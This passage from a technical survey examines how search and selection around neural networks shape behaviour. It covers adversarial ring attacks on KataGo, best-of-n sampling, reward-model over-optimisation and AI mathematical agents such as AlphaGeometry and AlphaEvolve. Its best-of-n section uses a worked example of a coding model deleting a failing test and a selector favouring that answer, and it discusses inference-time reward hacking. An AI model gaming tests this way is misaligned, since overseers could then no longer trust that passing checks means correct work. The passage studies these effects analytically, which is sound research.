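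The researchers also tested whether more search could correct individual mistakes. An expert chose ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move, each the last position in its game where KataGo could still have won. KataGo found a winning move in two of them with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000. The researchers then gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

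Search therefore corrects some misjudged rings, but only with a lot of computation. The attacker can keep training until it finds rings that the search can't correct. Leela's forgotten puzzles are much easier to correct because accurate values are available after a single move.

KataGo did better with more search, although the improvement was too slow to protect it. Its case is therefore milder than lookahead pathology, in which searching deeper makes decisions worse. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) reviews work on this effect, which researchers first studied in artificial games in the 1980s and later observed in certain sub-games of chess.

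### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that a small fraction of games, at first about 0.08%, started from ring positions. KataGo soon stopped losing to the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether this defence and two others would withstand newly trained attackers.

For their own defence, they alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training a new attacker against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo beat the attackers from all previous rounds but remained vulnerable to new ones. It had also become weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of games to the original KataGo when both used 4,096 visits.

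The table shows how often attackers won at two lengths of search. All of these attacks use rings.

| KataGo version | Attacker | Wins, shorter search | Wins, longer search |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Original | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
| December 2023 | Retrained | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | Retrained | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
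| After nine rounds | "Atari" attacker | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |

The last row shows that search can correct ring errors when the trap is shallow. This attacker is named after *atari*, the Go term for a group that the opponent can capture on the next move. It leaves many stones in atari, and KataGo eventually fills one of its own group's last liberties. A human can defend by not making that move, and a moderate search usually avoids it too. Training this attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the KataGo version it beats, so that version can be exploited with relatively little computing power when its search is short.

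Without using a ring, another attacker led KataGo to give away two stones when the superko rule, which forbids repeating earlier positions, prevented KataGo from taking a stone back. The attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but did worse as KataGo searched longer. Wu wrote in the discussion of *Beyond the Board* that the policy and value heads share this error, but that search corrects it more easily than the ring errors because it lasts only two or three moves. He had found that the raw network's outputs did not change when he changed the superko rule.

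For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. Convolutional layers combine information from neighbouring points, which could have explained the trouble with large rings, while a transformer can compare distant points directly. An attacker retrained against the new network still won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, so the convolutional design is not the only cause. A transformer might learn the same faulty way of counting liberties.

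*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested a hybrid of the two designs against the original attacker. It describes the hybrid as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable to some ring positions. There seems to be no published attack on a KataGo network newer than the May 2024 one, and no demonstration that a newer network can resist a freshly trained attacker. The weakness may therefore persist in 2026, but the evidence is about two years old.

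### When an error in the network predicts the engine's move

The two cases suggest that understanding the network helps most in predicting the engine's play where search keeps the network's errors. Someone who knew that KataGo's network misjudges large rings could predict that the whole engine would lose them, but knowing only that Leela's policy drops certain winning sacrifices would usually lead to a wrong prediction of the engine's move.

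The chess data contain a small test of this rule. In 49 of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, even the long search from Leela's training failed to choose the winning move. Sandmann and colleagues confirmed with Stockfish that the move wins in all 49. In most of them, the value head rated the position after that move as losing, so the search visited it only a few times. When both heads are wrong, Leela's search can keep the error, as KataGo's does.

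The superko trick shows that a wrong value head does not always make the engine err. Both of KataGo's heads make that mistake, but a longer search gets past it within a few moves. Whether the engine keeps an error therefore depends on how far the misjudgement extends compared with how far the search reaches, so the engine can keep an error at 512 visits and correct it at 4,096.

The rule is also too narrow, because the network can predict the engine well when neither makes a mistake. In the 23,601 puzzles that Leela's policy solves, the normal engine almost always plays the right move at every search budget that Sandmann and colleagues tried. The prediction fails when the search results favour a different move from the policy's first choice. When the network's evaluation of the position stays the same along the lines that the search examines, an explanation of the network explains much of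 the engine's behaviour.

How well a researcher can predict the engine also depends on which part of the network they understand. In the forgotten puzzles, the policy head predicts the engine's move badly, but the value head's estimates after the two candidate moves favour the winning one in 97.0% of cases. A researcher who understood both heads would therefore predict the engine's moves much better than one who understood only the policy head. They would still have to apply the value head to positions after the current one, which means doing at least a small part of the search.

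Before relying on an explanation of the network, a researcher can measure how quickly an error disappears as the engine searches longer. Tseng and colleagues propose a similar measure, inference-compute robustness. It compares how fast an engine's win rate rises with more search when it plays an attacker and when it plays a copy of itself whose search length stays fixed. A much slower rise against the attacker indicates that search is failing to correct the weakness. By this measure, none of the defended versions was strongly robust against the best attackers.

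The most useful predictions about KataGo came from studying games rather than activations. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the ring attack from the attacker's game records and played it without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and also beat KataGo when it made 100,000 visits per move. Knowing which positions the network misjudges was enough to beat KataGo, but fixing the weakness may require knowing why it misjudges them, since KataGo was still vulnerable to new variations after training on examples of known attacks.

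## Best-of-n sampling: when a selector makes the choice

A chess engine can correct its network's mistakes by searching ahead. Many language-model agents use a simpler arrangement called *best-of-n sampling*, which has three steps:

1. The controller sends the same prompt to a language model n times.
2. A selector scores each answer.
3. The controller returns the answer with the highest score and discards the others.

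The language model is the *generator*. The selector is often a reward model that has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers.

*Majority voting* needs no scores. In the baseline version in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026), the controller groups the samples by answer and returns the answer with the most votes. This suits questions with short answers, since two essays almost never match. *Weighted voting* adds up the selector's scores in each group instead of counting votes. If nine samples answer 12 with an average score of 0.3, and seven answer 15 with an average score of 0.6, then 12 wins the majority vote by 9 to 7, but 15 wins the weighted vote by 4.2 to 2.7.

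### How selection changes the probability of an answer

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, derive the probability that best-of-n returns a particular answer y, assuming that no two different answers have the same score:

F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

F(y) is the probability that one sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winning score is no higher than y's only if all n samples score no higher, which is why the powers appear.

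Suppose a generator gives answer A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. The table applies the formula to two selectors with opposite preferences.

| Answer | One sample | Best of 4, selector prefers C, then B | Best of 4, selector prefers A, then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 6% | 94% |
| B | 30% | 35% | 6% |
| C | 20% | 59% | 0.2% |

Majority voting would return A more reliably as n grew, because A is the generator's most likely answer. The generator's probabilities therefore determine the outcome under voting, and explaining them explains most of the agent's behavior. Under best-of-n, the same probabilities can lead to the results in either of the last two columns.

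The effect is larger for rare behaviour. If a behaviour has probability p in each sample, it appears at least once in n samples with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) uses this formula to calculate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The same formula applies to bad behaviour. If a coding model deletes a failing test in 2% of its answers, at least one of 64 samples will delete the test about 73% of the time. If the selector ranks such answers first, perhaps because the remaining tests all pass, the agent deletes the test in about 73% of tasks. A selector that ranks them last returns one only if all 64 samples delete the test, which practically never happens.

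The generator still limits how often best-of-n can return a given answer. The formula of Beirami and colleagues implies that best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample. With n = 64, an answer that the generator gives once in a million samples can therefore appear at most 64 times in a million, however much the selector favours it.

### How far the output distribution moves

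Researchers often summarise the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the answers the agent returns and those the generator writes. The usual formula for best-of-n is

log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 3.17 nats for n = 64, a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Many papers treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound. It is exact only in the idealised case where the generator never gives the same answer twice and no two answers tie. If the generator's most likely answer has probability δ, the true divergence falls short of the formula by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 64 and δ of one in a million, the shortfall is at most 0.008 nats.

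The formula therefore works well for long pieces of writing but poorly for short answers. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. In the test-deletion example, a selector that prefers deletion and otherwise picks at random moves the distribution by 2.26 nats.

*BOND* (2024) describes best-of-n as a reweighting of the generator's distribution. In the idealised case, an answer that outscores a fraction u of the generator's answers becomes n · uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. With n = 64, the best answers become 64 times as likely, while an answer at the 90th percentile becomes about twelve times less likely. Only the top 6% of answers become more likely. Nearly all of a best-of-64 agent's output therefore comes from this top 6%, which a researcher who reads a few typical samples from the generator will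 hardly see.

The selector scores the returned answer higher than a fresh sample from the generator at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 80% for n = 4 and 98.5% for n = 64. Whether the answer is better depends on how accurate the selector's scores are.

### Replacing the selector

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows how much accuracy depends on the selector. The experiment used the same generator throughout, a small Microsoft model called Phi-3-Mini, with four different reward models to choose among 8,192 answers per question. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), mathematics and chemistry questions from the MMLU exam, and harder mathematics problems (MATH). The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with the generator alone.

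| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

The MMLU figures are uncertain by about six points either way, so OASST may have made no difference there. On GSM8K the uncertainty is only about one point, and OASST clearly made the agent worse than the generator alone.

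Phi-3-Mini's weights are the same in every row. A researcher who understood them completely would know which answers can occur, how often each occurs and how the model arrived at the reasoning in each one, but not why the agent returned one of the 8,192 answers rather than another. That choice depends on what the reward model scores highly.

### Finding a right answer and recognising it

A selector can pick a correct answer only if the generator produces one. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. On MATH, the coverage of a tiny model, Pythia-160M, rose from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000. On competitive programming problems,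 however, no Pythia model produced a correct program in 10,000 tries, so no selector could have helped.

The bug fixes came with automatic tests that identified the successful attempts. Without such tests, much of the benefit disappeared. On MATH, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. But when majority voting or a reward model picked the final answer, accuracy rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% at best. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation–verification gap as coverage minus the success rate after selection. In the MATH example, this gap grew from about 42 points to 57.

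A selector can stop benefiting from more samples if its checker accepts some wrong answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a selector that picks at random among the answers a checker accepts. Suppose 2% of answers are correct, and the checker accepts all of them along with 5% of the wrong ones. It accepts 6.9% of all answers, and 29% of those are correct. With 64 samples, the selector returns a correct answer about 29% of the time. Taking a million samples would raise coverage from 73% to nearly 100% but would not improve the selector's accuracy.

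Predicting coverage is harder than the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ suggests, because p varies from problem to problem. If p is 2% on every problem, coverage with 64 samples is 73%. If p is 4% on half the problems and zero on the rest, the average is still 2% but coverage is only 46%. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves more generally that n samples per problem, even on an unlimited number of problems, do not determine coverage beyond n samples without further assumptions. A safety tester who draws 100 samples per prompt therefore needs such assumptions to estimate how often a selector with 10,000 samples would have a dangerous answer to choose from.

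Training also changes how quickly coverage grows. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the negative logarithm of the pass rate follows a power law in the number of samples, and that this law steepens with more training compute. Generators trained with more compute therefore gain more from each increase in n, so the selector's quality matters more.

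### Why the highest-scoring answer can be a bad one

A reward model only approximates what people want, and when it chooses from a larger pool of answers, it is more likely to pick one it overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers that the gold model had labelled. The proxy then selected the answer it rated highest out of n, and the gold model scored that answer.

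The gold score first rose with n and then fell, following the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues found the formula using n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

They also changed the generator. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, because its answers were already better. But the divergence at which the gold score peaked and the gap between proxy and gold scores were almost the same for both models. This suggests that the over-optimisation came mainly from the selector, though two generators from the same family are limited evidence.

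Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. If a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of the winner's advantage in score reflects true quality. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of noise makes the winner worse than its score suggests but never makes true quality fall as the score rises. True quality falls only if the selector has a worse flaw, such as errors concentrated among the answers it scores highest.

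Khalaf and colleagues built such a case with 60,000 answers to one prompt. Their proxy was correct on most answers, but among the top few per cent, higher scores meant lower quality. When the errors affected only the top 5%, a well-tuned alternative to best-of-n already did 10% better at about 50 samples. So few samples are enough because, by the formula for rare behaviour, at least one of 50 answers falls in the top 5% about 92% of the time, and best-of-n then always chooses one from that group. A person who compared the proxy's scores with true quality on randomly chosen answers would find that they agreed 95% of the time.

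Their alternative, soft best-of-n, picks an answer at random with probability proportional to e^(λ · score). A large λ gives ordinary best-of-n, and λ = 0 ignores the scores. Khalaf and colleagues also proved that, under fairly general conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. This makes searching for the best setting practical, but the search needs some true scores for calibration.

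*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) gives an example of mistaken selection, in which OASST chose among answers sampled from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

In one of their questions, Sarah has 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond has half as much as Sarah. The task is to find the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts, which is 100 pounds. The answer that OASST ranked first out of 1,000 laid out its work in numbered steps, but halved David's 100 pounds instead of Sarah's 400 and arrived at 50. It also didn't use the required format for the final answer. The generator made the mistake, but explaining why a user would see this answer instead of one of the other 999 requires looking at the selector.

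### When best-of-n is the right method

These failures do not make best-of-n a poor method in general. Huang and colleagues derived a limit on how far its answers fall short of those from a better comparison model. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, and with quality on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is at most

C/n + ε√n

C is larger when the generator rarely produces the comparison model's good answers, and ε is the reward model's typical error. More samples reduce the first term because a good answer is more likely to be among them. They increase the second because the selector has more chances to pick an answer it overrates. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, both terms are 0.1 at n = 100. At n = 10,000, the first is 0.001 but the second is 1, so the formula no longer guarantees anything.

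Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal when the generator meets a strict condition on how well it covers good answers, but not under a weaker, more realistic condition. They proposed another algorithm that is optimal under both conditions and keeps its guarantee as n grows. The two conditions coincide for tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. In many of their experiments, the difference between the methods was not statistically significant.

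Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the earlier analysis by Huang and colleagues, including Block, was wrong to measure average true quality. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between pairs of answers, and multiplying all their scores by ten doesn't change which answer wins. Sriraman and Block therefore measure how often the returned answer would win a comparison. By this standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal. Both papers find that too large an n does harm, and Sriraman and Block offer a variant that provably avoids it.

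The largest safe n depends on how much the selector has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M) and tried n up to 8,192. The best gold score each proxy could reach grew in line with √(log M). Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%. A curve based on log M fitted the smallest proxy's results almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but on either curve the gains from additional comparisons diminish rapidly.

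### Interpreting the reward model

If the reason for a choice lies in the reward model, researchers can try to interpret that network too. A typical reward model is a language model whose final step produces a single score instead of probabilities for the next word:

score(y) = w · h(y) + b

Here h(y) is the list of activations after the network has read answer y, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The difference between two answers' scores is w · (h(y₁) − h(y₂)), which is a natural starting point for explaining why one beat the other.

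*reward-lens* (2026) is a software library built on this idea. It replaces the vocabulary in standard interpretability tools with the direction w. For example, its logit lens computes a provisional score at each layer, and its activation patching compares a preferred answer with a rejected one. Its developers tested it on two reward models with 8 billion parameters, using about 695 pairs of answers for each. These pairs differ from the top few answers out of thousands, where over-optimisation occurs.

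Other projects use *sparse autoencoders*, networks that learn to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature will have a recognisable meaning. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds its score from such features. One responds to structured, analytical content such as calculations and code, and another to ethical themes such as privacy and respect. A reward model that relied too heavily on a feature like the first could score the wrong laundry answer higher because of its numbered steps, though nobody has shown that this happened in OASST.

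*SAFER* (2025) applies the same technique to safety judgments and contrasts it with reward models that split their score into named parts such as honesty and safety. These parts help a user see which consideration decided a case, but they don't show how the network computes each one.

Features found in this way may not be stable. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports difficulty replicating a published set of features for human preferences with all the settings and underlying models tested. This may be partly because the original work used a different model to represent the answers.

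Yu and colleagues use a reward model's activations without interpreting them. They trained a small network to predict those activations on ordinary answers. When its prediction for a new answer is poor, the answer is probably unlike the ordinary ones, so the controller lowers the answer's score. On GSM8K, this raised accuracy at 512 samples from 71.5% to 81.1%, and the wrong laundry answer fell from first place to 996th. On BigBench-Hard, using the reward model's score reduced accuracy. The controller reached 22.1% when it ignored that score and chose the most ordinary answer, but 11.0% when it combined the two.

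Selectors are practical for this kind of research because the n answers stay the same when the reward model changes, whereas changing a chess network requires a new search. A researcher can remove a feature from the reward model, score the same 64 answers again with 64 runs of the model, and see whether a different answer wins.

### When the generator is its own selector

Huang and colleagues note that the score can also come from the generator itself. The controller might prompt the model to grade each answer or to pick one from all the samples. The agent then contains only one network, but it still writes and judges answers in separate computations on different prompts, so an explanation of how it writes them does not automatically cover how it judges them.

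Judging an answer may be easier than writing one. Leela's value head, for example, usually gave high scores to winning moves that its policy head had ranked too low. But if the model has learned something false, it may both write the wrong answer and approve it. KataGo's search had a similar problem because it relied on the same network that had evaluated the ring wrongly.

Asking the model to judge repeatedly does not necessarily help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* points out that a judge that wrongly accepts an answer once tends to accept it again, and that other judges tend to accept it too. Suppose a model accepts a particular wrong answer 60% of the time. A majority of three judgments accepts it 65% of the time, and a majority of nine 73% of the time. Repetition removes random mistakes but makes a mistake more likely if the model already makes it more than half the time.

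### Training the selection into the network

Developers can also train the generator to do well under best-of-n sampling and keep that sampling in the finished agent. According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), such a generator learns to mix its best answers with more varied ones, since the selector will discard the failures. A single sample from this generator is therefore an especially poor guide to what the agent returns.

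The alternative is to distil best-of-n into the generator, much as AlphaZero's policy head learns from its search. *BOND* trains a model so that a single sample follows the best-of-n distribution. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) uses distillation for a voice assistant because, with a selector, the assistant could not start speaking until the model had finished writing every candidate answer. The developers took the model's weakest turns in real conversations, sampled alternatives, scored them, and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring alternative to the lowest.

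One round of distillation can at most match best-of-n with the original generator, but developers can repeat it. If the first round copies best-of-64 perfectly, a second round of best-of-64 is equivalent to choosing the best of 4,096 original answers. The limit on the divergence rises from 3.17 to 7.3 nats, so a few rounds can take the model past the point where the selector's errors start to dominate.

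After perfect distillation in the test-deletion example, the model deletes the test in 73% of single samples, with no selector running. Probes, patching and steering can now be applied to the forward passes that produce this behaviour. They may show how the model comes to delete the test, but explaining why training raised the rate from 2% to 73% still requires the old selector's scores.

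## Language models inside programs that check or search exactly

A reward model can score a wrong answer above a right one, but some tasks allow an exact check. A computer can verify every step of a formal proof, or run a program and measure its result. Several well-known mathematical agents pair a language model that makes proposals with ordinary code that deduces, tests or verifies. When researchers compared these language models with much simpler sources of proposals, the simpler sources sometimes did as well.

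### How AlphaGeometry proves a theorem

AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for olympiad geometry, combines a small language model with a symbolic engine. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, describe its loop:

1. The engine derives every statement it can from the problem's premises. If it reaches the conclusion, the proof is finished.
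2. Otherwise, the model reads the problem and suggests one new construction, such as the midpoint of a side.
3. The engine adds the new point to the diagram and tries again.

Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. If the engine can't find a proof, the model can suggest adding D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so the engine can derive that the angles at B and C are equal.

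The engine applies geometric rules of the form "if X, then Y". It also turns equalities between angles, ratios and distances into linear equations and solves them. For example, it derives b = d from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d. The engine alternates between the two methods, using the results of each in the other, until neither produces anything new, usually within seconds or minutes. It always derives the same statements from the same premises, but it cannot add points.

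To teach the model which points help, the researchers generated nearly a billion random sets of premises and let the engine derive what followed. They then traced each conclusion back to the premises it needed. When a proof used a point that the conclusion did not mention, that point became an example of a useful construction. About 9 million of the 100 million distinct proofs they kept contained such points. The controller also runs its own search, keeping the 512 most promising sequences of constructions in each round, for up to 16 rounds.

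### What the model adds to the geometry engine

Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The engine alone solved 14. The same engine solved 15 with points suggested by GPT-4, a far larger general model. It solved 18 with points from hand-written rules and 25 with points from AlphaGeometry's own model. The hand-written rules ran on 250 parallel workers for 1.5 hours to match AlphaGeometry's computing power. On this evidence, the trained model let the engine solve 11 more problems than it could alone.

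Later work makes that contribution look smaller. Wu's method, which dates from the 1970s, translates a geometry problem into polynomial equations and checks algebraically whether the conclusion follows. Trinh and colleagues credited it with solving 10 of the 30 problems. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) reran it on a laptop and solved 15, although their software could not express four of the problems. Fourteen of the solutions took less than five seconds each.

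Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine together solved 21 problems without a language model. These include two that the full AlphaGeometry had missed, which brings the combined total to 27, and only six of those needed the language model's suggestions.

Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) replaced the model with an even simpler way of choosing which points to add to a diagram, in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*. Their system, HAGeo, makes up to 4,096 attempts per problem and adds a handful of points in each. It solved 25 problems when it picked the points at random and 28 when it gave priority to points that seemed geometrically special, such as a midpoint that happens to lie on an existing circle. It finds these special points by computing coordinates for the diagram.

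| Source of added points | AlphaGeometry's engine | HAGeo's engine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 15 |
| Random choice | not reported | 25 |
| Hand-written rules | 18 | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry's model | 25 | not reported |

Only comparisons within a column hold the engine fixed. HAGeo's engine took an average of 1.75 seconds per problem, against 42.77 for AlphaGeometry's on the same machine, so it can try about 24 times as many constructions in the same time. HAGeo's engine can also reason about two differently defined points that turn out to be identical. The two sets of hand-written rules differ as well. Random points therefore matched AlphaGeometry's model only when paired with a better engine, and nobody has reported how that model would do with HAGeo's engine.

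Duan and colleagues also built a set of 409 problems, of which AlphaGeometry solved 177. With 2,048 attempts per problem, HAGeo solved 204 when it chose points at random and 263 when its choices were guided. AlphaGeometry was at a disadvantage because the researchers cut its search from 512 sequences to 16 to fit the machine. Trinh and colleagues had found that a cut to eight lowered its score on the IMO problems from 25 to 21. The comparison between random and guided points is fairer. Quadrupling the random attempts added 14 problems, while choosing the points better added 59. Good suggestions clearly matter, but on these problems they don't have to come from a neural network.

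The language in which users state problems can matter as much as the model or the search. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that AlphaGeometry2 solved 84% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54% for the first version. The share of those problems that the system's language could express rose from 66% to 88%. If the first version had solved the newly expressible problems at the same rate as those it could already express, its score would have risen to about 72% with no improvement in the model or the search.

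### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search for programs

FunSearch, another DeepMind system, searches for mathematical objects by evolving the programs that build them. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applies it to the cap set problem, where the goal is to find the largest set of points in a grid with three values per coordinate such that no three lie on a line.

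People wrote most of the program, which starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that does not complete a line. The language model rewrites only the function that assigns priorities. In each round, the controller samples two earlier versions of this function, favouring those that scored well, and puts them in a prompt in order of score. The model writes a third version, which the controller runs and scores by counting the points in the resulting set. Working programs join a database divided into populations called islands. Every four hours, the controller empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a good program from one of the remaining islands.

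FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Each experiment used about a million samples from the model, and only four of 140 experiments found this set. The researchers chose a fast model over a better one, and found that their results did not depend much on which model they used. They think the model probably makes little use of the problem's context and supplies varied, valid programs that occasionally contain a good idea.

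AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, extends the approach to longer programs. For many problems it evolves a search procedure, which then has a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best object found so far. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* reports that, on more than 50 mathematical problems, the system matched the best known result in 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the language model designs the search strategy but ordinary processors run it, because running the search many times takes less computation than calling the model repeatedly. An AlphaEvolve result can therefore come from a numerical search that ran without the language model.

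### Replacing evolution with simpler sampling

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests whether the evolutionary components are necessary by comparing ShinkaEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, with two simple methods. The first, best-of-n sampling, generates programs independently and keeps the best. The second generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran, and asks for another batch. Neither method favours high-scoring programs when it builds a prompt.

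Independent sampling, sampling in batches and ShinkaEvolve each had $20 per problem and used models from the Gemini 2.5 family. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and sampling in batches did so on six. Both counts include two problems on which all three methods tied. The researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the exact counts are uncertain. The two sampling methods also fell well short of AlphaEvolve on a sphere-touching problem in 11 dimensions, where they reached 438 and AlphaEvolve reached 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert hints.

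The results depended heavily on the advice and problem formulation that people supplied before the search. ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in all three runs when its prompt contained expert advice, but in only one of three without it. On another problem, AlphaEvolve and all three tested methods lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers restated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, all three tested methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large.

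In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) gave several methods the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 600,000 tokens for each of 40 programming-contest problems. They counted the tokens in every prompt, which matters because evolutionary prompts that contain several old programs use many tokens.

| Method | Programs tested per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | 27 | 1,402 |
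| Independent sampling | 96 | 1,426 |
| Repeated revision from fresh starts | 54 | 1,560 |

In the last method, the model writes a program, sees its test results and revises it for up to six turns before starting again. Independent sampling again did about as well as evolution, but this method beat both by more than 130 points, so feedback on individual programs helped considerably. Detailed test results also improved the repairs. The model fully repaired 52% of partly failing programs in the next turn when it saw details such as error messages, compared with 36% when it saw only a total score and the number of valid cases. Final scores were also lower without the details, but that difference could be due to chance.

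Other evidence favours evolution. *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design* (2024) tested four evolutionary methods with nine models and concluded that the search was important. *CodeEvolve* (2025) ran ablations on AlphaEvolve's problems with an open 30-billion-parameter model. Only the versions whose prompts included other programs from the population beat AlphaEvolve's results. This is partly compatible with Gideoni and colleagues' findings, since their batch method also shows the model earlier programs. The benefit may come mainly from giving the model programs to build on, and less from the elaborate rules for choosing them.

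### When a different model matters more than the search

FunSearch's results depended little on the choice of model, but that is not true of every program search. Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison with other models. Under the judging rules for this part, the methods scored between 1,431 and 1,664 with Claude. With Gemini 3 Flash, independent sampling alone scored 1,843, and the five methods tested differed by only 42 points. The comparison is rough because the runs came from separate batches and an equal number of tokens does not cost the same with each model. Even so, changing the model had a larger effect than any change of search method.

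The number of attempts probably explains much of the contrast. FunSearch samples one short function a million times inside a program that people designed, so it can succeed even if the model rarely writes a good version. Xu and colleagues' methods test only a few dozen complete programs, so they need a model that writes good ones more often.

### Proofs in which the model does most of the work

General models now find proofs with very little code around them. In 2026, Nature reported that Liam Price, who had no formal mathematical training, had used ChatGPT to solve problem 1196 in the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The strategy, which surprised specialists, was found without a geometry engine or an evolving population.

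Agents that write formal proofs usually have more support. Lean, the most widely used system for such proofs, is a programming language in which a proof is code that a computer can check. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) attempted 353 open Erdős problems with an agent that combined evolutionary search with a specialised prover, and solved nine. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, a much simpler agent also succeeded when it had enough budget, though the full agent sometimes needed fewer attempts.

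The largest example is the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published it in September 2026. Dozens of Claude agents worked for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. People wrote only the one-line statement of the final theorem and occasionally commented on priorities.

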